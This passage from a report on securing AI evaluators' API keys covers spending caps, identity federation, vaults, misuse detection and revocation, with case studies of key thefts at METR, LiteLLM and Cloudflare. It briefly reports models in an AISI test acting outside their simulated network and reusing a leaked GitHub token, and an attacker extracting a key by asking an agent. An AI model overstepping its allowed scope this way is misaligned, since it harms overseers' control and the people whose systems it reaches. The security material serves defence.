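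A spending cap would have prevented most of this loss. The next month, Google introduced monthly caps for individual Gemini projects, which Stephen and Babar (2026) announced in *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs*. The caps act after a delay of about ten minutes, and the customer pays for any usage in the meantime, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site. The thief in Mexico spent about $1,715 an hour on average, or about $286 in ten minutes, so with a cap of $200, the company would have lost less than $500. A faster thief would exceed the cap by more, and Google Cloud advises customers to set their caps slightly below what they can afford.

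Anthropic's customers can cap each workspace's monthly spending, as well as its requests and tokens (the chunks of text that models process) per minute on each model. OpenAI has similar limits for each model in a project, including a daily request limit.

Choosing a spending cap is hard for evaluators because a large evaluation costs a lot and can look like theft. But even a generous cap would have helped METR. At the thief's average of nearly $29,000 a day, a monthly cap of $50,000 would have stopped the spending in less than two days instead of about three weeks. The thief could have started again the next month if METR still hadn't noticed.

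A spending cap also lets a thief cause an outage. Once the thief's requests have used up the budget, the owner's requests fail too. For an evaluator with one week to test a model, losing a day this way could be worse than the bill. A customer with a separate project for each evaluation can at least confine the outage to one of them.

Customers also depend on the provider to keep offering spending caps. OpenAI removed hard caps from its API earlier in 2026 and restored them on 22 July, according to Torii, a software vendor.

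Request caps protect the most sensitive models least, because a thief can do damage with a handful of requests, and any cap high enough for an evaluator to work would allow that many.

### Workload identity federation

A customer can also replace a permanent key with workload identity federation. A program proves who it is with a signed statement from a system its organisation already uses, and the AI company then gives it a temporary token. Anthropic made this generally available on 17 June 2026, according to its *Secure access to the Claude Platform with Workload Identity Federation* (2026).

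An evaluator might run its tests on GitHub Actions, a service that runs programs automatically from a GitHub repository. Anthropic's *Workload Identity Federation* describes three things an administrator must set up first. The issuer is the system whose signatures Anthropic should trust, in this case GitHub's. The service account is the identity the tests will use at Anthropic. The rule connects the two, for example by allowing programs from the evaluator's test repository to act as that service account. The rule also sets what the resulting token can do and how long it can last.

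Each time the tests run, the exchange works like this:

1. GitHub gives the program an identity token, a short signed text that states facts such as the repository and branch the program came from.
2. The program sends the identity token to Anthropic, along with the ID numbers of the rule, the organisation and the service account.
3. Anthropic checks the signature using GitHub's public keys and compares the stated facts with the rule.
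4. If everything matches, Anthropic returns an access token, which the program attaches to its requests as it would an API key.
5. Shortly before the access token expires, the program's software repeats the exchange.

OpenAI uses the same design and calls the rule a "service account mapping". Exactly one active mapping must match the identity token. If two match, OpenAI refuses the exchange, which is safer than adding their permissions together.

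The access token's lifetime determines how long a stolen copy works. Anthropic calculates it in seconds as:

T = max(60, min(L, 2R))

L is the lifetime set in the rule, and R is the time left on the identity token. If L is 3,600 seconds, the default, and R is 600 seconds, then twice R is 1,200 seconds. That is between 60 and 3,600, so the access token lasts 1,200 seconds, or 20 minutes. It stays valid for ten minutes after the identity token expires.

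According to OpenAI's *Workload identity token exchange*, an access token expires within an hour, or sooner if the identity token that the program exchanged for it expires first.

| Time left on the identity token | Anthropic's access token, with L = 3,600 | OpenAI's access token, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 1 minute | 10 seconds |
| 10 minutes | 20 minutes | 10 minutes |
| 30 minutes | 60 minutes | 30 minutes |
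| 60 minutes | 60 minutes | 60 minutes |

Anthropic describes the extra time as a small margin. With the default settings it is at most 30 minutes, which is long compared with the seconds or minutes that thieves need. Customers can set L as high as 24 hours, but by default Anthropic rejects identity tokens whose total lifetime exceeds an hour, so the access token can last only about two hours unless the customer raises that limit too.

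Stealing the identity token is less useful. By default, Anthropic accepts a token with a unique ID only once, so a copy is useless after the real program has exchanged the token. If the thief exchanges the copy first, the real program's exchange fails, which might prompt someone to investigate. Customers can turn this protection off when their system can't produce new identity tokens often enough.

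Short token lifetimes don't help much against an attacker who stays on the machine, because the attacker can request a new token whenever the program could. METR's attacker had that kind of access, so federation alone might not have ended the theft sooner.

#### Rules that match too much

Everyone who uses GitHub Actions gets identity tokens from the same issuer. The signature shows only that a token came from GitHub, so the access rule alone must distinguish the evaluator's programs from everyone else's. Suppose the evaluator's GitHub organisation is named "acme" and the administrator writes a rule that accepts any repository whose identity begins with "repo:acme". A stranger could register an organisation named "acme-tools" and get a genuine GitHub token that matches. Adding a slash after "acme", to make "repo:acme/", prevents this.

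Both companies block some careless rules. Anthropic rejects a rule that checks only the token's intended recipient, since every token from the issuer might pass. OpenAI permits a wildcard only at the end of a value, after some other text. As documented, neither restriction seems to prevent the "acme" mistake.

The ID numbers the program sends wouldn't stop the stranger for long. Anthropic's *WIF reference* describes the settings file that contains them as safe to publish. That is reasonable when the rule is tight, but when it is loose, the ID numbers may be the only obstacle, and they protect access no better than a secret model name does.

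A rule limited to the right organisation can still be too broad. If it accepts every branch of a repository, anyone who can run a program from any branch can get a token, including a contractor who never had permission to use the restricted model. If the rule accepts only the main branch, code has to get into that branch first, and a colleague may review it.

#### A compromised identity provider

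Federation shifts trust to the issuer, which signs the identity tokens. An attacker who could sign as the issuer could impersonate every program whose access rules accept that issuer's tokens, and the forged tokens would pass Anthropic's checks. Most customers use a large cloud company or GitHub as the issuer, and those companies probably protect their signing keys better than an evaluator protects its API keys. A group that runs its own issuer has to protect the signing keys itself.

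A thief may find it easier to steal the credential used to obtain identity tokens. Anthropic warns that using a permanent cloud key for this purpose undermines the arrangement. A thief with that key can keep obtaining new tokens, so the organisation still has a permanent secret to protect.

A thief who steals a token with administrative powers might use it to keep access after the token expires. Anthropic's customers can let a program obtain a token that manages their organisation's settings. Anthropic restricts which rules such a token can create, but it permits rules that give access to models. A thief with a one-hour token might, for example, add a rule that trusts an issuer they control. OpenAI doesn't allow federated tokens to manage an organisation.

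#### The key that someone forgot to remove

Anthropic's SDKs, the software libraries that developers use to call Claude, look for credentials in a fixed order: first a credential written directly into the program, then an API key stored in the machine's settings, then the federation settings. If the old API key hasn't been removed, the program uses it and never attempts the exchange. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Workload Identity Federation* warned that a leftover key "silently shadows federation".

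A team can believe it has moved to short-lived tokens while its program still sends a permanent key with each request. The program keeps getting answers, so nothing appears to be broken. Anthropic provides a command that shows which credential the program is using, and tells customers to delete the old key once they have confirmed the switch. Deleting it matters even if no program uses it any more, because a copy in an old script would still work.

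OpenAI made the opposite choice for Codex, its coding agent. If either of the two federation settings is present, federation takes precedence over any API key or stored login. A mistake in the settings may then cause an error, which is inconvenient but much easier to notice than a program silently using the old key.

### Keeping keys away from agents

An AI agent can use services that require credentials without seeing the credentials itself. With a vault, the agent asks for a connection by name, and separate software adds the credential after the request leaves the agent's environment, so the agent never has a credential it could reveal.

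*API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* reports a test of one such vault, made by the company Corvic. The vault passed all 16 checks that the researchers ran in September 2026. Code in the agent's environment could use a GitHub account, but the researchers found no GitHub credential in its settings, its files or the requests it prepared. They also sent requests to three websites that repeat back whatever they receive, and the credential didn't appear in any reply.

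The result is encouraging but limited, because the researchers work for Corvic and didn't test some likely attacks, such as a website that redirects the request elsewhere. One connection also failed, without exposing anything, because someone had configured the vault to send the key in a header when the service expected it in another part of the request.

A vault doesn't restrict what a credential can do. The researchers used their own judgement to score eight threats on a scale up to 25, before and after adding the vault. The score for a user pasting a secret into a prompt fell from 25 to 4. The score for a connection with too many permissions fell only from 20 to 15, because an agent with permission to delete files can still delete them through the vault. Indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads, fell from 25 to 12, the second-highest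 score with the vault in place.

In METR's March theft, the attacker got a key by asking an agent for it. If the key had been in a vault on another machine, the agent couldn't have handed it over. The attacker could still have told the agent to send requests on their behalf, but only while they controlled the agent's server, and they couldn't have sold the key or used it elsewhere.

An evaluator can keep the key to the restricted model outside the environment where the tested agent runs commands. The evaluator's own relay can add the key to requests, as METR's internal proxy might. A commercial vault could do the same job, but it would give intruders another key-holding service to target.

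## How would anyone notice that a partner's key is being misused?

METR took about three weeks to notice that a stranger was using its API key, and gives three reasons for the delay. Its evaluations use so many tokens that heavy usage didn't stand out. Its internal dashboard didn't show all users the requests that had exceeded a rate limit. Because the model's developer had provided the credits for free, there was no budget to run out.

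METR's staff were also used to odd errors. Unreleased models produce many rate-limit and API errors, and METR says many of these don't reflect high usage. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) lists similar problems for other evaluators, including bugs that appear only after hours of testing, servers that time out on very large models, and "crushingly low rate limits". When a thief uses up part of an account's rate limit, the evaluator's own requests start to fail. These failures are a useful clue, but the evaluator has good reason to blame the developer's servers.

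An evaluator's normal work looks like abuse by most measures a monitoring system can use. Agents send requests all night from rented machines, and usage jumps when a new model arrives. Someone testing safeguards may send hundreds of slight variations of one forbidden prompt. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* describes this as an attack called best-of-N jailbreaking. A provider that learns to ignore such traffic from an evaluator will probably also ignore it from someone who has stolen the evaluator's key.

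In February, a month before the theft, METR wrote that it collected logs from most of its platforms in one place, checked them for signs of compromised accounts, and escalated any alert that stayed unresolved for 12 hours. But the thief could send requests to the developer without going through METR's network, so METR's logs probably held little trace of them. METR has since extended its logging of API usage and begun monitoring for unusual use of its keys.

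### What a daily cap would have done

A spending cap limits the loss even if nobody notices the theft. For METR, the calculation is simple:

$600,000 ÷ 21 days ≈ $28,600 a day

$2,000 × 21 days = $42,000

A $2,000 daily cap would therefore have cut the loss over the same three weeks by 93 per cent. It might also have shortened the theft. At the average rate, the thief would have reached the cap after about an hour and 40 minutes each day, and any legitimate requests on the same account would then have failed until the next day. Staff would probably not have dismissed these daily failures as random errors for three weeks.

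The developer would have had to enforce this cap, because a thief who sends requests directly can bypass any limit in the partner's own proxy. For a large planned evaluation, the partner could ask the developer to raise the cap for a few days.

An alert at $2,000 would not interrupt anyone's work, but someone has to act on it. If METR's staff had taken 12 hours to respond, the thief would have spent about $14,300 in that time, about 2 per cent of the actual total.

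### Which signals are there, and who can see them?

A lab can see every request that reaches its endpoint, but it may not know what the partner planned. The partner, which does know, sees only the requests that pass through its own systems and whatever the lab's dashboard shows. In METR's case, for example, the lab could hardly have known that the extra usage on METR's key matched none of METR's evaluations.

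| Signal | Who can see it | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| New network | The lab, or an intermediary | Evaluators often rent new machines, and a thief may use the partner's own server |
| New client software | The lab, or an intermediary | A thief can copy the name that honest software sends |
| Unusual hours | The lab, and the partner if its dashboard shows times | Agents run overnight |
| Volume | The lab, the partner and any intermediary | Evaluations are large, and a careful thief stays small |
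| A model the key never requested before | The lab, and the partner if its dashboard lists models | New evaluations often involve a new model |
| Content of requests | The lab or an intermediary, depending on the terms | Harmful prompts are part of the job, and a thief can send dull ones |

An intermediary can hide much of this from the lab. If a partner uses a model through Amazon's Bedrock, AWS may retain the prompts and answers, but the model's developer doesn't receive them, according to AWS's *Data retention*. AWS reviews the content only for models whose developer requires human review. A key-holding service sends requests to the lab from its own servers, so an intruder working through the service appears to come from the same network as its honest customers.

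Requests for unfamiliar models can be more informative than the table suggests. A lab knows which models it has offered to each partner, so it can investigate only requests for others. An account that tries ten model names nobody gave it is probably guessing, even if the server refuses every request. If Anthropic or its vendor had watched for this, they might have noticed the Discord group looking for Mythos Preview, provided the group guessed wrong a few times first.

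Monitoring content is harder. OpenAI's automated systems look for suspicious cybersecurity activity on its most capable cyber models and may suspend access when that activity passes a threshold. *Cybersecurity checks* says the systems may occasionally flag legitimate research, and tells customers to contact support if they need access back before a seven-day period ends. A seven-day suspension could use up an outside evaluator's whole test period.

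Disabling safeguards can also remove a way to detect misuse. AISI had disabled OpenAI's cyber classifiers for an evaluation that began on 25 July 2026. During the test, models from OpenAI and another lab took actions outside the simulated network they were supposed to attack. OpenAI (2026) reports that AISI's security monitoring detected unusual data transfers on 28 July, and that AISI contained the activity within about an hour. OpenAI learned of the incident on 3 August.

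Nobody had stolen a key in that case, but the traffic that revealed the problem was on the partner's side, which suggests that a lab can't rely on watching its endpoint alone. OpenAI said it would review what it expects of outside testers, including how they handle credentials and monitor their tests.

A lab and its partner could also compare records. If the lab gives each request an ID, as Anthropic does, a partner that sends everything through one proxy could log the IDs it receives. The lab could then supply a list of all requests made with that key. Any ID that appears only on the lab's list came from outside the proxy, except for a few harmless mismatches that timed-out requests might leave. Neither side has to judge what counts as unusual, and the partner doesn't have to reveal its prompts. The comparison would miss an intruder who uses the proxy.

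### Why most alarms are false

Misuse of partners' keys is presumably rare, so even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms. In an invented example, a lab checks 500 partner keys once a day for 200 days, which makes 100,000 checks. A thief is using the key in 10 of them. A detector that catches 90 per cent of misuse and wrongly flags 1 per cent of honest use would raise 9 correct alarms and about 1,000 false ones.

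It therefore raises 9 real alarms and about 1,000 false ones, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real. In general:

share of alarms that are real = mc ÷ (mc + (1 − m)f)

Here m is the share of checks that involve misuse, c is the share of misuse the detector catches, and f is the share of honest use it flags. The next table changes one assumption at a time. All the numbers are invented.

| Assumption | Real alarms | False alarms | Share that are real |
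|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| The detector flags 0.1% of honest use | 9 | 100 | 8% |
| Two independent detectors must both raise an alarm | 8 | 10 | 45% |
| Misuse occurs in 1% of checks | 900 | 990 | 48% |

Requiring two alarms would prevent most false alarms, and miss one more theft, if the two detectors' errors were independent. With evaluators, they often won't be. On the first morning of an evaluation, the partner may request a new model from new machines at high volume, which sets off three detectors at once for one innocent reason. A partner could reduce these false alarms by telling the lab in advance when a test will start and which addresses it will use.

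The last row shows why an outside warning is valuable. When METR learned in May that hackers were targeting it, misuse was much more likely than on an ordinary day, so alarms that staff might otherwise have dismissed deserved a closer look. METR shut off internal access to sensitive data while it worked out the scope of the attack.

False alarms take up staff time, and people who have dismissed a hundred of them will probably look less carefully at the next one. After the March theft, METR added new alerts and worked to remove alerts that were only noise.

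### Planted keys and one key per tester

A honeytoken mostly avoids this problem, because nobody has an honest reason to use it. *Breach Detection at Scale with AWS Honey Tokens* describes a system that Bourke and Grzelak built at the software company Atlassian. The system creates real AWS keys that have no permission to do anything. When someone tries one, the request fails and AWS logs the attempt. A program then looks up where the company had planted the key and alerts the person responsible for it. The alert includes the sender's network address, the client software and the attempted action.

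An evaluator could put a different honeytoken on each laptop and server and in each shared folder. The one that raises an alarm then shows where the intruder has been. But the evaluator would need the lab's help to make a honeytoken that imitates a key to an AI model, because only the lab's servers can detect an attempt to use the fake key.

A honeytoken that has triggered no alert is only weak evidence that nothing has leaked. Bourke and Grzelak posted tokens publicly on a code-hosting site and a text-sharing site for about a week. Outsiders used 82 per cent of the tokens on the code-hosting site, each about 30 minutes after it appeared, but only 9 per cent of those on the text-sharing site, between 12 hours and two days after they appeared. A honeytoken also triggers no alert if an intruder takes only the real key, as METR's thief may have done.

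The model under test may also set off an evaluator's honeytoken. During AISI's July evaluation, GPT-5.6 Sol reused a GitHub token that another lab's agent had left in public, and an agent that finds a honeytoken on its machine might try to use it too. The evaluator would want to know, but the alert would be a finding about the model rather than evidence of a break-in.

Giving each tester a separate key helps the lab trace genuine leaks. If a key turns up on a relay, the lab knows which tester it belonged to. Separate keys also make extra usage easier to see. Suppose ten testers each spend $3,000 a day, and a thief adds $2,000. On a shared key, that raises spending by 7 per cent, which could look like a busy day, but on one tester's key it raises spending by 67 per cent. If that tester is on holiday, any usage is suspicious.

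The lab can then cut off one person, rather than everyone as with Sora. OpenAI's cybersecurity checks now distinguish between users if the customer's software labels each request with a "safety identifier" for the user. OpenAI may then suspend only that person, after human review and warnings. Without labels, it may suspend the whole organisation. But the sender writes the label, so a thief with the key could presumably use another user's identifier. A separate key for each person is better evidence of who sent a request because the provider issues it, although it can't show whether its owner shared or lost it.

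### Monitoring against confidentiality

In *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, Anthropic says that misuse of stolen business credentials is "difficult to detect without the ability to monitor traffic", and gives this as one reason for its 30-day retention rule. Anthropic doesn't retain API conversations by default for its less capable models, so customers of its strongest models get less privacy than other customers.

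Many companies objected to Anthropic's data retention requirement. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, reports that Microsoft restricted internal use of the models, and that banks, hospitals and law firms had trouble reconciling the requirement with their duties to protect data. The headline overstates the change. In September, Anthropic offered eligible customers temporary zero retention on Fable 5 and 5.1 but kept the requirement as the default for Mythos models.

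Another reason for evaluators to object is that they don't want the lab to see the test. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, point out that if test questions end up in a model's training data, its later scores are a poor measure of its real ability. Questions about weapons or hacking may also be dangerous in themselves. Bucknall and colleagues note that the makers of the ARC-AGI reasoning benchmark tested OpenAI's o3 model only on a "semi-private" set of questions, not their fully private set.

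They call the general situation a mutual privacy problem, in which each side needs something that the other wants to keep private. In their notation, P is what a side keeps private, R is what it requires from the other side, and the subscripts M and E stand for the model's owner and the evaluator. The problem exists when both of these sets contain something:

P_M ∩ R_E and P_E ∩ R_M

An evaluator may need a model without safeguards, which the lab wants to restrict. The evaluator may also want to keep its prompts private, which would be a problem if the lab insists on reading them to look for stolen keys.

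OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says the company gave outside evaluators early versions of models, some with fewer safeguards, and "zero-data retention where needed". The lab could therefore have the fewest records of how some of its most sensitive keys are used.

The published rules for ordinary and vetted customers differ in what stays on record and who may read it:

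| Arrangement | Prompts and answers | Who may read them |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, default | OpenAI may keep them for up to 30 days, or longer if necessary | OpenAI |
| OpenAI, zero retention with Private Safety Processing | Stay in storage the customer controls | The customer; OpenAI receives only an alert's category and severity |
| Anthropic, Mythos and Fable models since version 5 | Anthropic keeps them for 30 days, or up to two years if flagged | A few approved Anthropic reviewers, for example after an automated flag |
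| Anthropic, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | Can stay in the customer's own cloud storage | The customer, who receives the flags |

Anthropic logs each time a reviewer reads a conversation, and the reviewer can't alter the log. OpenAI reserves the right to withdraw zero retention from particular customers on particular models. It may then keep and read the content that its classifiers flag if it needs to investigate or prevent severe risks.

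Private Safety Processing and Enterprise Frontier Safeguards both attempt a compromise in which automated systems look for patterns across many requests without the lab's staff reading them. Anthropic says its version will look for signs of stolen credentials, and planned to make it broadly available in the autumn of 2026.

When a key is stolen, it matters who can act on an alert. OpenAI can use the limited signal it receives to decide whether to restrict access, according to its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). Anthropic's flags go to the customer, so the customer has to staff the alert queue, as Help Net Security notes in *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*. A bank can probably staff it overnight, but a group of four evaluators can't. If the person misusing the key also reads the alerts, the system may not help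 at all. Help Net Security also notes that Anthropic doesn't say how long a period its systems analyse, so outsiders can't tell whether a thief could avoid detection by spreading requests out.

If the partner keeps the logs, there is another copy to protect. OpenAI's contracts with evaluators treat the outputs of unreleased models as OpenAI's confidential information, and METR's May incident showed that such transcripts can end up in the wrong database.

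A simpler compromise is for the lab to keep only metadata, such as the time, network address, model name and size of each request. Metadata is enough for five of the six signals in the earlier table. Help Net Security explains that a stolen key's requests look ordinary one at a time. That is a good reason to keep records over several weeks, but not to keep the prompts. Anthropic's case for keeping the text is stronger for other kinds of misuse, such as espionage spread over many innocent-looking tasks.

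Zero retention may already allow this, since OpenAI separately defines "system data", which includes usage statistics and billing information but not customers' content. Metadata reveals some details of an evaluation, such as roughly how many tasks it contains and how long they take, but not the questions.

A more ambitious approach hides the test from the lab and the model from the tester. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) describes a trial by the privacy-technology group OpenMined with AISI and Anthropic. The three organizations put a model and a set of biology questions in a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer whose contents are hidden even from the machine's operator. Each side could approve or refuse every computation, so a thief with only the evaluator's login would still have needed the lab's approval. But the trial used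 GPT-2, a 2019 model that is tiny by current standards. Nobody could realistically approve every request in an agent evaluation, which can involve thousands of requests, each depending on the last answer.

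## How quickly can access be withdrawn, and why do old keys stay alive?

Deleting an API key is quick once somebody knows which key to delete. Shutting out an intruder can take much longer, because the intruder may hold other credentials by then and may have created new ones. The work has five steps:

1. Find out that a credential has leaked or that someone is misusing it.
2. List every credential the intruder could have taken, including any that the first one gave access to.
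3. Disable all of them.
4. End live sessions, meaning logins and short-lived tokens that the intruder already has and that may still work.
5. Remove any foothold, such as a new user account or remote-control software.

Cloudflare, a company that protects and speeds up websites, published an unusually detailed timeline of these steps in *Thanksgiving 2023 security incident* (Prince, Graham-Cumming and Bourzikas). An automated alert reached the security team at 16:00 on 23 November 2023. Staff disabled the service account that the intruder was using 35 minutes later. They took another 48 minutes to find and disable a user account that the intruder had created. The intruder had also installed Sliver, a remote-control tool, and was last active at 10:44 the next morning, almost 19 hours after the alert. Staff removed Sliver at 11:59. Counting only the 35 minutes taken to disable the first credential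 would therefore understate how long the intruder kept access.

### What each kind of shutdown stops

| Action | What it stops | What may keep working |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting an API key | Requests with that key | The owner's other keys, and anything the thief created with this one |
| Disabling a user or service account | Keys tied to that identity | Other people's keys and, at some providers, tokens already issued |
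| Removing a model entitlement | The account's requests for that model | Other models and stored files |
| Removing a federation rule | New short-lived tokens | At some providers, tokens already issued |
| Waiting for a token to expire | That token, at a known time | The thief's access until then, and afterwards if they can get another token |

For a lab worried about a restricted model, removing the partner's entitlement to it is probably the best first move. This takes one change to the lab's own records and covers every key the partner has, including keys that nobody has listed. The partner can keep using public models. The removal takes effect immediately only if the lab's servers check the entitlement on every request instead of reusing an earlier result.

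### Do tokens outlive the rule that produced them?

With workload identity federation, a customer writes a rule specifying which programs can get short-lived tokens. According to Anthropic's *Archive Federation Rule*, archiving the rule immediately stops programs from using it to get new tokens, but existing tokens stay valid until they expire. If a thief copies a one-hour token issued at 10:00 and the customer archives the rule at 10:05, the thief can keep using Claude until 11:00.

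According to *Manage WIF with the Admin API*, Anthropic won't archive a service account while a live rule refers to it, so someone who starts with the service account in an emergency gets an error and has to deal with the rule first. The instructions don't specify whether archiving the service account afterwards ends the remaining tokens early.

In OpenAI's Codex, by contrast, disabling a rule also revokes the tokens issued through it, according to OpenAI's *Codex federation rule reference*. Editing the rule does not revoke them, so a customer who responds to a theft by tightening the rule leaves the stolen token working. OpenAI recommends disabling the rule in an emergency, because archiving it has the same effect but can't be undone.

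Customers manage federation for OpenAI's ordinary API separately, and OpenAI's guide to it doesn't cover what happens to existing tokens when someone disables a rule. But OpenAI still applies its usual service account, project and IP allowlist checks to requests made with these tokens, so removing the service account's access would probably stop a stolen token from working.

AWS can't revoke temporary credentials, but it checks their permissions on every request, according to AWS's *Permissions for temporary security credentials*. A customer can therefore make a credential useless before it expires by removing all its permissions. AWS's *Revoke IAM role temporary security credentials* describes a button that does this for a role, which is a set of permissions that several people or programs can take on. The button denies every action to anyone whose session began before a cut-off, which is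 set about 30 seconds in the future to give the change time to spread. Everyone using the role then has to get new credentials, and AWS warns that they may lose unsaved work. Google Cloud customers can revoke some types of token but have to wait for others to expire.

These differences come partly from how providers check tokens. A server can accept a signed token after checking only its signature and expiry time. This is fast, but it leaves no central record to delete. To cancel a token early, the provider has to make its servers also check a list of cancelled tokens or the account's current permissions.

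If a provider can't cancel tokens, the customer can still set them to expire quickly. OpenAI suggests ten minutes as a starting point for Codex. At that setting, a thief could keep using a stolen token for at most ten minutes after the customer removed the rule.

### LiteLLM's master key

LiteLLM, the maker of the package that attackers tampered with twice in 2026, quickly noticed that it had leaked keys but still lost control of its code. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) traces the October attack to a settings file that was added to a public GitHub repository on 27 May. The file contained the master key to an internal platform for running AI agents. The team soon overwrote the file and recognized that the exposed keys needed to be revoked, but nobody revoked the master key.

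GitHub can keep an overwritten version of a file available to anyone who has its ID, and Wang's account links to the overwritten version of this file. The attacker may have copied the key in May or found it later.

On 10 October, 136 days after the leak, the attacker used the key to enter the platform. The platform's agents proposed changes to code on GitHub, so LiteLLM had given the platform a GitHub token. This token belonged to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation and carried the owner's full permissions. GitHub also treated the token as having already passed two-factor login, so it didn't require another check before sensitive changes.

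That evening, the attacker ran programs in two internal repositories to collect two engineers' tokens, then deleted the records of the runs within minutes, according to The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026). The attacker also got into several other internal systems and searched them for more keys, mainly ones for calling AI models.

On 21 October, the attacker tried to make LiteLLM's release system take its code from a lookalike repository. The change needed an approval that the attacker couldn't get, so they used the owner's token to switch off the approval requirement. Publishing a release normally also required approval from a special account locked to a device in LiteLLM's office. But LiteLLM had relaxed this rule the same week to speed up bug fixes, so any two engineers could publish. The attacker started the release with one stolen token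 and approved it with another. Wang points out that even if the office-device rule had still been in force, the attacker could have removed it with the owner's token.

The malicious version appeared at about 11:40 UTC. A researcher at the security company Upwind reported it at 12:06, and LiteLLM learned of it shortly before 13:00. PyPI, the public index that distributes Python packages, froze the release at 13:23. A second set of copies, on the Docker registry, stayed up until 14:20 because it was early morning in California and LiteLLM had to wake the people who could remove them.

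LiteLLM then removed everyone from its GitHub organisation except one trusted account, and began revoking all tokens for its internal systems and suppliers. Revoking the master key in May would have prevented this attack.

### The four credentials Cloudflare missed

The intruder who got into Cloudflare in November 2023 used credentials stolen a month earlier from Okta, a company that manages logins for other businesses. Cloudflare discovered the Okta-related attack on 18 October. Its first public account, *How Cloudflare mitigated yet another Okta compromise* by Zaman, Ferreira and colleagues, credited a prompt response with containing the attack. Okta told customers the next day and shared guidance on rotating credentials, according to CRN's *Cloudflare Discloses ‘Limited’ Impact From Okta Breach*.

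Cloudflare meant to replace every credential that had leaked, which came to thousands. It missed four because staff wrongly believed that nothing used them:

- A token that gave remote access to Cloudflare's Atlassian software, which included its internal wiki and bug tracker.
- A service account with administrator rights in the bug tracker.
- A service account for the system that stored Cloudflare's source code.
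- A credential for an AWS environment with no customer data and no connection to the main network.

Even if "thousands" meant only 2,000, Cloudflare had replaced 99.8 per cent of them. The remaining 0.2 per cent was enough.

The intruder began testing the credentials on 14 November and entered the wiki and bug tracker the next day. On 16 November, they created an account that looked like an ordinary employee's, to keep access if Cloudflare disabled the service account. They read 36 tickets, including some about replacing secrets and about Cloudflare's response to the Okta breach. They later copied 76 code repositories to the Atlassian server, and Cloudflare assumed the intruder had taken the contents. A few of the repositories contained encrypted secrets, which Cloudflare also had to replace.

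Cloudflare received the alert on 23 November only because the intruder added the service account to an administrator group. It found no sign that the intruder had reached customer data or its global network. As a precaution, it replaced more than 5,000 production credentials, examined 4,893 systems and restarted every machine in the network. Much of its technical staff worked on this until 5 January.

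### Why old keys stay alive

Cloudflare's mistake shows the harm a poor inventory can do. Its staff skipped four credentials they believed were unused, but that belief was a good reason to revoke them, since revoking an unused credential breaks nothing. A useful inventory would record what each credential opens, which program uses it, when it was last active and who can replace it. The provider's logs can supply the date of last use more reliably than asking staff.

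A list of keys to revoke is only enough if someone is responsible for finishing it. LiteLLM knew which keys it had to revoke, but one stayed active for more than four months. Wang doesn't explain why. A simple test would have caught the mistake, whatever its cause. The tester sends a harmless request with the old key and keeps the task open until the server refuses it.

Teams also hesitate because revoking a key can break a working product. Proof, which issues API keys to businesses, tells customers to create a replacement before they revoke a leaked key, so that their applications keep running. That order is sensible for routine rotation, where the team creates a new key, installs it wherever the old one was, checks that everything works, and then revokes the old one. But the product already works before the last step, so a busy team may never revoke the old key.

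Replacing a leaked key before revoking it leaves the thief with a working key while the team updates its software. That may be reasonable for a shop that would lose a day's sales in an hour's outage, if the key opens only a public model and has a low spending cap. If the key opens an unreleased model, the evaluator should revoke it first and accept the interruption.

Warnings can also go to the wrong person. The first xAI key stayed active for about two months after an alert went to the employee who had leaked it. An employee who leaks a key may miss the email, not know how to revoke the key, or have left the company. Cloudsmith, which hosts software packages, notifies both the user and the workspace's owners when one of its keys leaks, so a second person can act. Alerting a security team with a shared inbox and someone on call would be better still.

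### Automatic revocation and its gaps

Code hosts and AI providers can work together to disable a leaked key without waiting for its owner to act. GitHub looks for keys in public repositories and public npm packages (shared JavaScript code). When it finds a key from a company in its partner programme, it alerts that company, which checks the key and decides what to do, according to GitHub's *Secret scanning for partners*. Anthropic joined the programme in August 2024 (GitHub, 2024). It automatically deactivates exposed Claude keys and emails the affected user, according to its *API key best practices*. Cloudsmith also belongs to the programme but leaves revocation to its customers, so membership doesn't guarantee that a leaked key will stop working.

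The default scan doesn't cover private repositories, and none of GitHub's scanning covers keys on ordinary websites, in prompts or on infected laptops. GitHub also has to know a key's format to detect it, and it adds formats as companies sign up, including two more in July 2026, according to its *Improvements to secret scanning and public monitoring* (2026). LiteLLM's master key opened a platform that LiteLLM ran itself, so presumably no outside provider could have deactivated it.

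AWS responds to an exposed key by attaching a quarantine policy to the affected user. The policy blocks certain actions, including starting servers, creating new keys and running models through Bedrock. AWS says the aim is to limit fraudulent charges without affecting existing resources. The key still works for any other action the user has permission to take. Sysdig criticized this in 2024, just after AWS had expanded the list of blocked actions.

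AWS's quarantine policy, as edited in March 2026, still doesn't block reading from Secrets Manager, the AWS service where customers store passwords and API keys. If the leaked key has permission to read them, a thief could use it to get an AI lab's key even during the quarantine. The policy also doesn't stop the user from switching to another role, where the quarantine wouldn't apply.

The quarantine's speed varied widely in published tests. In a test described in Xebia's *What happens when you leak AWS credentials*, AWS quarantined a key 67 seconds after it appeared on GitHub. Someone was still using the key to list resources 13 seconds later. In the Codatus test in June 2026, the same protection took hours. This may be because Codatus made existing repositories public, which GitHub may scan more slowly than newly uploaded code.

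In April 2024, an AWS key planted on the code host GitLab stayed public for a week without any response from GitLab or AWS, according to ramimac.me's *Intentionally Leaking AWS Access Keys* (2024). GitLab's secret detection was off by default, and its automatic response required the most expensive plan. With both switched on, a planted key was quarantined in 22 seconds. No thief used the first key, so the missing protection did no harm in this test.

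Customers can add their own automation. The UK Ministry of Justice has a program that completely disables an exposed AWS key, quarantines the user and alerts an on-call engineer. The engineer confirms that the key is off, finds out how it leaked and replaces any other credentials the user could have had. Disabling the key avoids the gaps in AWS's list, but it also breaks whatever was using the key.

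### What a lab should be able to do within minutes

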